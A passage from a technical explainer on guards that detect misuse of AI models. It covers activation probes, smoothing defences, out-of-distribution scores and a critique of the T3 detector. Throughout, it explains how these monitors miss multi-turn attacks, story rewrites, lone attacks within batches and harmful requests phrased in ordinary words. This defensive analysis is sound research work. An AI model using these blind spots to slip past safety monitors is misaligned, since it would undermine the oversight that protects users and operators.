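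The rolling window avoids both errors on long prompts, but it doesn't solve the other distribution shifts. It missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation gradually becomes harmful. A ten-token window is poorly suited to evidence spread over several messages. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The moving average missed only 14% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

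The overall ranking depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Kramár and colleagues combine the errors into a weighted test error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The rolling window's weighted error was 2.6% and attention's was 3.5%. When they cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its original value and reset the thresholds, the two were almost level, at 0.88% and 0.94%, although attention then missed 92% of the long attacks.

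The results also varied with the random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they repeatedly resampled these runs, the rolling window beat ordinary attention more than 99% of the time, but they could not distinguish it from the other leading designs. On standard classification tasks with similar training and test data, the attention probe did at least as well as the rolling window, so the window's advantage seems to come from the change in length.

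### Computing cost

Smoothing over rewrites during use takes a lot of computation. Scoring ten paraphrases, for example, requires ten rewrites by a language model and ten extra passes through the guard. Consistency training adds no computation to each request. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard with LoRA on a single graphics processor with at least 32 GB of memory.

Randomised smoothing needs one classifier pass for every noisy copy, and a large certified radius requires many copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.6.

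For erase-and-check, the number of versions to check depends on where an attacker may add tokens:

| Attack on a prompt that is 100 tokens long after the attack | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20 tokens in one block anywhere | About 2,000 |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | About 167,000 |

Kumar and colleagues also tried variants that need less compute but have no certificate. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions with DistilBERT caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with automatically generated suffixes, and took 0.03 seconds per prompt.

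Smoothing over tokens takes almost no compute compared with smoothing over rewrites, because the protected model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate guard would take about 8 billion. A moving average adds one stored number, so their system uses it instead of the 16-token window when running.

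An attention probe does not have to revisit earlier tokens either. For each head, it can store the running average and total weight, then update both as each token arrives. The main expense arises if developers train on long inputs, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues found that this made training 22 times as expensive and gave a weighted test error of 2.4%, compared with 2.6% for the rolling window.

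## How detectors measure unfamiliarity

Smoothing cannot correct a mistake that a classifier makes on every version of a request. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector ignores the harm label and flags a request when its OOD score, which measures how unfamiliar the request is, passes a threshold. Six OOD scores are in common use.

| OOD score | Computed from | An input looks unfamiliar when |
|---|---|---|
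| Maximum softmax probability | The classifier's probabilities | No label gets a high probability |
| Energy | The classifier's logits | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations, and the mean and spread of each class | It is far from every class mean, relative to the spread |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | Embeddings of stored examples | Few stored examples are nearby |
| Perplexity | A language model's token probabilities | Its wording is hard to predict |
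| Ensemble disagreement | Probabilities from several classifiers | The classifiers contradict each other |

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, which is the detector's miss rate. Many papers call this rate FPR95 because they count familiar inputs as the positives. The 95% convention makes methods easy to compare, but few services could handle flags on 5% of their familiar requests. If the threshold were set to flag fewer of them, the miss rates would be higher than the ones below.

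### Confidence and energy

A classifier with one logit f for each label converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_y = e^(f_y) / Σᵢ e^(f_i)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest p_y, which is the classifier's confidence. A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. BanglaVeilGuard's uncertainty score is 1 minus this probability.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that confidence can rank inputs usefully even when its values are misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90. On text, results depended on how much the new material differed from the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95.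 For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. The tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

Confidence makes two kinds of error when used as an OOD score. A familiar but ambiguous question about household chemicals looks unfamiliar because the classifier's confidence is low, and the unfamiliar fake bank message looks familiar because the classifier's confidence is 0.97.

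Energy uses the logits before the softmax function discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as follows, leaving out a temperature that is normally 1:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ e^(f_i)

Suppose a guard gives one request the logits 0 and 4, and another the logits 6 and 10. The logits differ by 4 in both cases, so both requests get probabilities of 0.018 and 0.982. Their energies are about −4 and −10, so the first request, which has the higher energy, looks less familiar. The logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. This sum is −0.018 for both requests because adding the largest logit cancels the difference between their energies.

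In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar pictures, replacing confidence with energy cut the average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUROC on pictures of textures fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

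Training tends to raise the correct label's logit on the training examples, which lowers their energy. This isn't guaranteed, because the cross-entropy loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. For example, adding 6 to both logits changes the energy but not the probabilities or the loss. In a ReLU network, logits can grow with distance from the data, so a very distant input may have very low energy and look extremely familiar.

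Energy is also useless for a classifier with a single logit z. Such a classifier is equivalent to one with the logits 0 and z, so its energy is log(1 − p), where p is the harm probability. A request with a harm probability of 0.03 has an energy of −0.03, and one with 0.97 has an energy of −3.5. Since detectors treat higher energy as a sign of unfamiliarity, they would rate requests as more unfamiliar the more harmless they looked.

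### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training examples, allowing for the fact that some activations normally vary more than others. Developers first record the activations z of each training example, often from the layer just before the output. They compute the mean μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary around the class means and how they vary together. For a new input, the squared distance from class c is

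d_c(z)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The OOD score is the smallest of these distances. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes a similar score in each layer of the network and combines the scores using learned weights.

For example, a class might have its mean at (0, 0), standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and no correlation between the axes. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 3/2 = 1.5 and 3/0.5 = 6. The first point is well within the normal range for the class, and the second is far outside it.

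The covariance matrix takes a lot of data to estimate. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) uses one matrix for all classes because individual classes often have too few examples. For the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A matrix estimated from a bank of 100 examples, like kNNGuard's, would have no inverse, so the formula would not work without some adjustment.

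A second weakness is that the method describes each class as one cloud around one mean. Suppose harmless requests form two tight groups, at −5 and 5 on some axis. Their mean is 0, where there are no examples, yet a request at 0 gets a distance of zero, the most familiar score possible. A misuse classifier puts recipes, homework and code into the same "harmless" class, so this could easily happen.

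### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Scoring by neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of a class. The OOD score is r_k(x), the distance from the input x to its k-th nearest stored example. If k is 3 and the three nearest examples are at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. Unlike kNNGuard's vote, this score does not depend on the examples' labels, and it doubles if every distance doubles.

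In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) combine distances from several layers. Because these distances may be on different scales, they divide each one by the average distance for training examples in that layer, then average the results. If a request's distance is 0.6 in a layer where the training average is 0.3, and 8 in a layer where the training average is 10, its score is (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4.

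The choice of k matters for rare subjects. If a bank has only ten requests about self-harm and k is 50, the 50th-nearest neighbour of a new request about self-harm must come from another subject, so the request looks unfamiliar even if it nearly copies a stored one. With k = 1, a single stray example makes any request near it look familiar.

Bahri and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a suitable threshold flags every input from regions where familiar data never occur, and that any other inputs it flags come from sparse regions. Under the most favourable form of their smoothness assumption, the density below which familiar inputs may be flagged shrinks in proportion to (k/n)^(1/(1+d)), where n is the number of stored examples and d is the number of dimensions. For MiniLM's 384 dimensions and a fixed k, halving that density would take about 10¹¹⁶ times as many examples. Real embeddings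 probably vary in far fewer directions, but the theorem does not use this, so it offers little assurance for text.

### Label smoothing

Neighbour distance works best when training examples of a class are packed closely together. Using label smoothing during training can pack them this way. It replaces each training label with a mixture of that label and an even split across all labels. With two labels and a mixing weight of 0.1, the target for a harmful example becomes 0.95 harmful and 0.05 harmless. Confidence smoothing is a different technique that averages scores over similar inputs.

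Earlier work found that confidence smoothing pulls the embeddings of each class together. Bahri and colleagues observed that unfamiliar inputs also move closer to the training examples, but by a smaller proportion. Suppose familiar inputs are normally 1 unit from their nearest neighbour and unfamiliar ones are 2 units away. If smoothing shrinks these distances to 0.4 and 1.2, the ratio rises from 2 to 3, and the two groups become easier to separate.

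The table gives the AUROC for some of their tests on small image networks, with k = 1 and a mixing weight of 0.1.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Confidence | Neighbour distance, ordinary training | Neighbour distance, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.697 | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.906 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.821 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
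| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.838 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits from another collection | 0.835 | 0.966 | 0.950 |

Label smoothing helped most where neighbour distance had done badly. With house numbers as the familiar pictures and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar ones, neighbour distance did worse than plain confidence without smoothing and slightly better with it. Smoothing made the result in the last row somewhat worse, but the "unfamiliar" digits there belong to the same ten classes as the familiar ones.

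None of these tests used text. In a misuse classifier, label smoothing would pull harmless requests together whatever their subject. It might also pull in novel misuse that the network already confuses with harmless requests, making that misuse look more familiar.

### Scaling a classifier's score by similarity

Scores based on a classifier's output and scores based on distance tend to fail on different inputs. Park, Jung and Teoh illustrate this in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* with a classifier of cats and dogs. A picture of a fox may fall in the narrow gap between the two classes, where the classifier's confidence is low but the distance to the nearest cat or dog is small. Far from both classes, confidence is high and the distance is large.

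Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

S(x) = s(x) × (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ · sim(zᵢ, z)

s(x) is the classifier's score for the input, normally the energy with its sign reversed, so a high value means the input is familiar. sᵢ is the same score for stored example i, and sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine distance. The sum covers the k examples with the largest products sᵢ · sim, so examples the classifier is confident about count for more.

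Suppose a classifier gives two requests the same score, 10, and k is 2. The first request has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to stored examples with scores of 8 and 9. Multiplying each similarity by its example's score gives 7.2 both times, and multiplying the average by 10 gives a final score of 72. The second request has similarities of only 0.2 and 0.1 to the same examples, so the products are 1.6 and 0.9 and the final score is 12.5.

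Park and colleagues tested NNGuide on ImageNet with a bank of 1% of the training pictures and k = 10. On the RegNet network, the average miss rate was 24.7% with energy, 31.3% with neighbour distance and 16.5% with NNGuide. On MobileNet, a smaller network, NNGuide missed 65.9%, slightly more than Mahalanobis distance at 64.9%. NNGuide would still rate a new kind of harmful request as familiar if it resembled stored harmless requests and the classifier was confident about it.

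### Perplexity and disagreement

Perplexity needs no misuse classifier. A language model reads the request and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The gibberish that some attacks append to a prompt has high perplexity. The fake bank message would have low perplexity because it is in ordinary English. A soup recipe in Welsh could have high perplexity if the model had seen little Welsh.

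Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under one model, not how much more probable it is under another source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a one-dimensional example. Familiar and unfamiliar data follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly ranks points by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with a mean far below 0, ranks points by their value and reaches 0.92. A better model of familiar text is therefore not necessarily a better detector. The ideal score is the ratio of a text's probabilities under the unfamiliar and familiar data, but computing it also requires a model of the unfamiliar data.

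An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained separately on the same task. Their disagreement is the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average of their individual uncertainties:

D = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

M is the number of classifiers, p̄ is their average probability, and H is entropy, which for two labels is 1 bit at an even split and 0 when one label is certain. The disagreement D is the entropy of p̄ minus the average of the classifiers' own entropies. If two classifiers both give a request a harm probability of 0.5, the request is ambiguous but D is 0. If they give 0.1 and 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but each classifier's own entropy is only 0.47, so D is 0.53. Disagreement can therefore distinguish an ambiguous request from an unfamiliar one, which confidence cannot do.

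It fails when the classifiers share a mistake. If both give the fake bank message a harm probability of 0.03, D is 0. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to score a request by the number of classifiers.

Li and colleagues argue that as classifiers train on more familiar data, their weights become more certain, so they should disagree less on all inputs, including the unfamiliar ones that disagreement is meant to detect. In their experiment, which used a Bayesian last layer on top of fixed image features, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument is strongest for small models, such as that one or a linear probe. Large networks can fit any amount of familiar data and still disagree on other inputs.

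### Training with example outliers

The scores so far use only familiar data, apart from whatever the underlying model learned earlier. Outlier exposure adds a second set of training examples that stand for the unfamiliar. The classifier learns the usual labels on familiar examples and an even split on the outliers:

L = L_in + α L_out

L_in is the ordinary cross-entropy, L_out is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and an even split, and α sets the weight of L_out. For a two-label classifier, an outlier with a harm probability of 0.03 adds 1.77 to L_out, and one with 0.5 adds the minimum, 0.69. Training with L_out therefore lowers confidence on inputs outside the familiar data, and ordinary training has no term that does this.

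Liu, Owens and colleagues reduced the confidence score's average miss rate from 51.0% to 8.5% by using a large collection of small pictures from the web as outliers for their CIFAR-10 classifier. Training the energy directly to be lower on familiar examples and higher on outliers reduced the miss rate to 3.3%. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a text detector that combines token representations and uses C4, a large collection of web pages, as stand-in outliers.

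*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) ranks training with outliers among the most effective approaches, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on familiar data or needs a special training procedure. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure also reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A misuse classifier with the same problem would become less sure about a known harmful request when it was reworded.

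Developers without real outliers can have a language model write some. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* for two tasks close to misuse detection: spotting toxic comments on news sites, and spotting harmful answers from BeaverTails to requests about non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating. They had Llama 3 70B write the outliers and fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to choose among three labels, the third being "out-of-distribution".

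The table shows the miss rates. The first two methods used a classifier trained only on familiar texts, and the classifier in the last column was trained on real outliers from the same source as the test.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Confidence | Energy | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | School maths problems | 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 92.3% | 70.4% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
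| News comments | Subtly toxic statements about minorities | 92.8% | 84.9% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical behaviour | School maths problems | 91.4% | 47.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4% | 92.9% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows come closest to novel misuse, because the unfamiliar texts cover other kinds of harm. Synthetic outliers helped there too, but the detector still missed more than half of these texts. In the row on sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the original task also fell, from 83.5% to 68.9%. A separate detector would not change the original classifier's predictions. When Abbas and colleagues tested a separate detector with news comments as the familiar texts, it missed 8.1% of film reviews and 14.5% of the toxic statements, about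 the same as with three labels.

These results depended on knowing the test sets in advance, because Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt to imitate each one. For drugs and weapons, the prompt named that category and listed examples of banned substances. For maths, it asked for word problems involving a person and some numbers. A developer could not write such a prompt for a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

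The guess can be rough when the outliers are very different from the familiar texts. A detector trained on synthetic maths problems and toxic statements flagged all the programming problems in another test, although its training had included no code of that kind. Outliers that resemble familiar examples are harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

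### Whether a classifier's features can show what is new

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar inputs, whichever score is used. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn features that would set an aeroplane apart, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat. If two inputs produce the same features, they get the same confidence, energy and distances, and no threshold can separate them.

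In one experiment, the network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. To estimate the best result possible with given features, Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector could not be trained on the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier made errors on the harder sets, and they treat those errors as the minimum for every feature-based method. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear score, such as neighbour distance, could in principle do better.

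Their evidence from text is weaker. A detector based on the uncertainty of a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 90% of the texts in two other datasets. But one of them, SNLI, uses the same task and three labels, so treating its texts as familiar may be reasonable. Poor test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar inputs. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still considers the wider objection compatible with its findings.

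For misuse, the objection applies most directly to a guard model fine-tuned on harm labels. If its training examples of harm are all about violence, fine-tuning may keep the features that reveal violence and weaken those that distinguish a bank's message from a friend's. Neither the classifier nor a detector that reads its last layer could then distinguish a request for a fake bank message from any other request to write a text.

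A detector can measure how unfamiliar a request is by using general-purpose embeddings from a model that was never trained on harm labels. Such a model has learned to represent many subjects, styles and languages, so its embeddings are more likely than a harm classifier's to preserve what makes a request new. Trust The Typical, a guard that models ordinary safe use, uses embeddings of this kind. A probe that reads the activations of an unmodified language model offers the same advantage, provided the detector uses those activations rather than the probe's last layer.

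Li and colleagues accept that broad training generally helps but do not think it removes the problem. Even DINOv2, a very large image model trained without labels on internet data, had more than 5% error in their linear test on one difficult set. Broader features also capture more irrelevant differences. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given set of unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average in networks trained on ImageNet. But the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

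General-purpose embeddings therefore address the problem of missing features better than the problem of irrelevant ones. They can still miss a difference that matters, as MiniLM did when it failed to separate supported answers from unsupported ones in Ronchetti's tests. They also capture differences unrelated to misuse, such as the language a soup recipe is written in.

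## Flagging whatever departs from ordinary safe use

Nobody can list every harmful use of an AI model in advance, but a developer can easily collect thousands of examples of safe use. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that a classifier trained on known harms lags behind attackers, because an attacker needs only one kind of request that the classifier has not seen. They therefore propose T3, a detector that learns only from safe requests and treats any large departure from them as a potential threat, without assuming what an attack looks like.

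This approach works only if safe use is regular enough for a sample to represent it and harmful requests fall outside that pattern. Nobody can list all the safe uses in advance, and a request for a soup recipe in Welsh may be as unlike the sample as a new attack.

To support the first condition, Ganguly and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts lay from their average. The distances closely matched those expected of 1,024 independent, normally distributed numbers. For such numbers, the average distance is about 32 and 90% of distances are between 30.8 and 33.2, so the prompts form a thin shell around the average. But high-dimensional data often behave this way, so harmful prompts could form a similar shell or lie on the same one.

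On the second condition, they argue that attacks must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. As with perplexity, this argument works for gibberish suffixes but not for the fake bank message.

### From safe prompts to a score

T3 starts with about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public datasets used to teach language models to follow instructions. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn every prompt into a unit-length embedding. T3 uses half the prompts as reference examples and the other half to represent new requests.

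T3 then compares each request with the reference examples by drawing a ball around every point. The ball around a reference example extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference examples. The ball around a request extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other requests in the test batch. With m reference examples, the four measures are:

- Precision is 1 if the request lies inside at least one reference example's ball, and 0 otherwise.
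- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the request, divided by k × m.
- Recall is the share of reference examples inside the request's own ball. It has nothing to do with the share of harmful requests a classifier flags.
- Coverage is 1 if the request's ball contains at least one reference example, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k is 1 and four reference examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their balls have radii of 1, 1, 1 and 2. A request at 2.5 is inside the balls around 2 and 4, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4 = 0.5. If the nearest other request is at 3.2, the request's own ball has a radius of 0.7 and contains only the reference example at 2, so its recall is 1/4 = 0.25 and its coverage is 1.

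Precision is 1 when density is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and coverage depends on recall in the same way. The three encoders produce twelve numbers per request, but six of them only indicate whether another of the twelve is above 0.

The last step fits a model to these twelve numbers for the safe prompts, without using any harmful examples. A Gaussian mixture describes the numbers as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives a high score to a request whose numbers are improbable. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead draws a boundary around most of the safe prompts.

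### What the theorems assume

T3 adapts an image detector that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *FORTE*. The theory for the image version covered normally distributed data with a large difference between the averages, while the theorems for T3 are more general. If the n requests in a batch come from the same distribution as the reference examples, expected recall is k/n, expected density is 1/m, and expected precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows.

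Now suppose that all the requests in the batch are harmful. If 30% of harmful requests lie where safe ones never occur, expected precision approaches 0.7. Even if harmful and safe requests occupy the same areas in different proportions, average coverage falls. Its limit is

1 − E[e^(−λk·r(y))]

Here r(y) is how common safe requests are at point y relative to harmful ones, λ is the number of reference examples divided by the number of requests, and E is the average over harmful requests. With λk = 1, coverage is 0.63 if safe and harmful requests have the same distribution. If r is 0.5 for half of the harmful requests and 1.5 for the rest, average coverage falls to 0.59.

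Coverage differs between the two halves that make up that average. Where r is 1.5, coverage is 0.78, so those harmful requests look more typical than safe ones do. The theorems show that the measures can distinguish two large collections, but they don't show that T3 will flag a particular harmful request. They also assume independent samples that grow without limit and a density of safe requests that never gets close to zero within its range.

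The proofs do not depend on harm and apply to any two collections that differ. A batch of harmless requests in Welsh would lower coverage in the same way.

### One request among others

A request's recall and coverage depend on the other requests the system receives. In the example on the line, moving the nearest other request from 3.2 to 2.6 shrinks the radius of the ball around the request at 2.5 to 0.1. The ball then contains no reference example, so recall and coverage both drop to 0, although the request at 2.5 has not changed.

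The effect reverses for a lone attack. Suppose an attack lies at 10, far from all the reference examples, and the nearest other request is an ordinary one at 3. The attack's ball has a radius of 7 and contains the reference example at 4. Its recall is 0.25 and its coverage is 1, the same as for the harmless request. A second attack at 10.5 would reduce both to 0.

The proof for expected recall implies that this holds well beyond the example. If every other request in the batch is safe, the distances from the attack to those requests and to the reference examples follow the same distribution, wherever the attack lies. A reference example is therefore as likely to fall inside the attack's ball as inside a safe request's. Recall and coverage on their own provide no information about a lone attack, so detecting it depends on precision and density.

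Ganguly and colleagues tested how much each pair of measures contributes to T3's accuracy. On four benchmarks, FPR@95 (lower is better) was 21–35% with precision and density alone, 0.1–3.9% with recall and coverage alone, and 0.1–1.6% with all four. Most of T3's accuracy thus came from recall and coverage, which depend on the batch. Benchmarks contain many harmful prompts of the same kind, whereas real attacks may arrive one at a time among ordinary requests. T3 would probably do worse on such attacks, with an FPR@95 perhaps close to 21–35%.

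Recall also depends on batch size. Its expected value for safe requests is k/500 in a batch of 500 but k/32 in a batch of 32, so a detector fitted to large batches could mistake small batches of safe requests for unusual input. A request on its own has no neighbours to set the radius of its ball. An operator could fill the batch with stored safe prompts, but then recall and coverage would again provide no information about an attack.

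### Strong and weak results

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the percentages in the table are probably the share of harmful prompts missed when T3 flags 5% of safe ones. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250.

The T3 results are for the SVM version. The last column gives the lowest figure among the trained guards and commercial services compared.

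| Harmful prompts from | T3's AUROC | T3's FPR@95 | Best other guard's FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3 1B) |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3 1B) |
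| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3 1B) |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3 does very well on offensive posts but badly on HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, which are closer to the requests a misuse classifier handles. On XSTest, T3 ranks prompts not much better than chance, while DuoGuard, a small guard model, has an AUROC of 0.842.

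Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement over the best alternative, but that figure compares T3 with DuoGuard, at 75.2%. Compared with Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, the improvement is about 26-fold. On Davidson, another set of offensive posts, switching the comparison to Perspective API reduces the improvement from about 18-fold to 3-fold.

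T3 also outperformed older out-of-distribution detectors by a wide margin, though the comparison was not always fair. Several of the older detectors, including NNGuide, need a classifier's logits. Ganguly and colleagues had to train a substitute classifier to supply them, which may have weakened those detectors' results.

The choice of encoder had a large effect. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, T3's FPR@95 on OffensEval was 39.8% instead of 2.0%. T3 still beat the older detectors given the same model, but the result undermines the claim that it works well with any encoder.

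OR-Bench tests for over-refusal with harmless prompts that guards tend to reject. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of these prompts, then tested it on another 1,500 and on 600 toxic ones. If the reverse definition is right, the Gaussian mixture missed 22.2% of the toxic prompts and the SVM missed 25.2%, each while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Because T3 was trained on OR-Bench's harmless prompts, the test doesn't show how often a version trained on general instructions would flag them.

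T3 takes fairly little time to run. Checking a batch of 8 to 64 finished answers took 60–156 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. DuoGuard was faster, while Llama Guard took 677 milliseconds for a batch of eight. When T3 checked answers about every 20 tokens as a model generated them, it added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The model generating the answers had only 125 million parameters, so the overhead may differ for larger models. These trials used batches of 32 and did not measure accuracy.

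### Harm, or just a different source?

The safe prompts in most of these tests are instructions to an AI model, while the harmful texts in the toxicity tests are social media posts, comments and similar material. A detector that only distinguished instructions from social media posts would do well on OffensEval without detecting any harm. A simple check would be to run T3 on harmless posts from OffensEval. If it flagged them as often as the offensive ones, it would be detecting the source of the text rather than harm.

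The same problem affects the tests on specialised subjects. T3 separated harmful prompts about code and human resources from general safe prompts with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.998. These figures don't show whether T3 would allow a harmless question about a payroll dispute.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested harmful prompts in 14 languages, and the AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language. Harmful prompts in English were as easy to detect as those in Hindi, so a change of language cannot be the main explanation for these scores. But an operator would need to know how often T3 flags harmless requests in Hindi, and the test does not measure that because it compared every language with the same pool of safe prompts.

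For WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it had a harmful label or an adversarial style, so T3 was scored as correct when it flagged a harmless prompt written like a jailbreak. Even so, its FPR@95 was 36.6% on the human-labelled part of the dataset.

OR-Bench is better evidence that T3 detects something related to harm, because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same collection. But in another test with a shared source, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. That test used hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired answers in which annotators preferred one to the other, and treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful.

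Ganguly and colleagues reply that the data is at fault, because even the preferred answers contain a lot of toxic material and some pairs differ by a single word. This is a fair objection to using hh-rlhf as a test of harm detection. It also raises a question about T3's training data, since an appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of safe prompts but the main text does not.

### Harmful requests in ordinary words

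Removing the difference in source would still leave harmful requests that look ordinary. Results from the simpler detectors in the comparison suggest that such requests are common. On AdvBench, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272, far below 0.5, so harmful prompts usually looked more typical than safe ones in these embeddings. The same pattern appeared on XSTest, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.229, and on BeaverTails, where distance to the nearest neighbours scored 0.221.

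T3 nevertheless reached 0.958 on AdvBench, possibly because AdvBench's prompts resemble each other. Each prompt would then have close neighbours in the test batch, which would make its ball small and its recall and coverage low, even if it lay near safe prompts. Researchers could test this by scoring AdvBench prompts one at a time among ordinary requests.

Ganguly and colleagues tried to answer the objection with HILL, a jailbreak method that turns a harmful demand into what looks like a student's question. They trained T3 on 1,250 safe prompts from the Dolly instruction dataset and tested it on 250 others and 46 HILL prompts. The AUROC was 0.98, and T3 seems to have missed only two attacks. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The HILL prompts also share a style, and the test included no harmless questions in that style, so T3 may have learned to flag the study-question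 framing.

Ganguly and colleagues accept that the approach fails where safe and harmful requests overlap. They recommend using T3 to find clear outliers and a model that can reason about intent for the rest. They also argue that every guard depends on its training data. This is true, but T3 lacks the harm labels from which a classifier can learn that two similar requests deserve different answers.

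### Reading the answer as well

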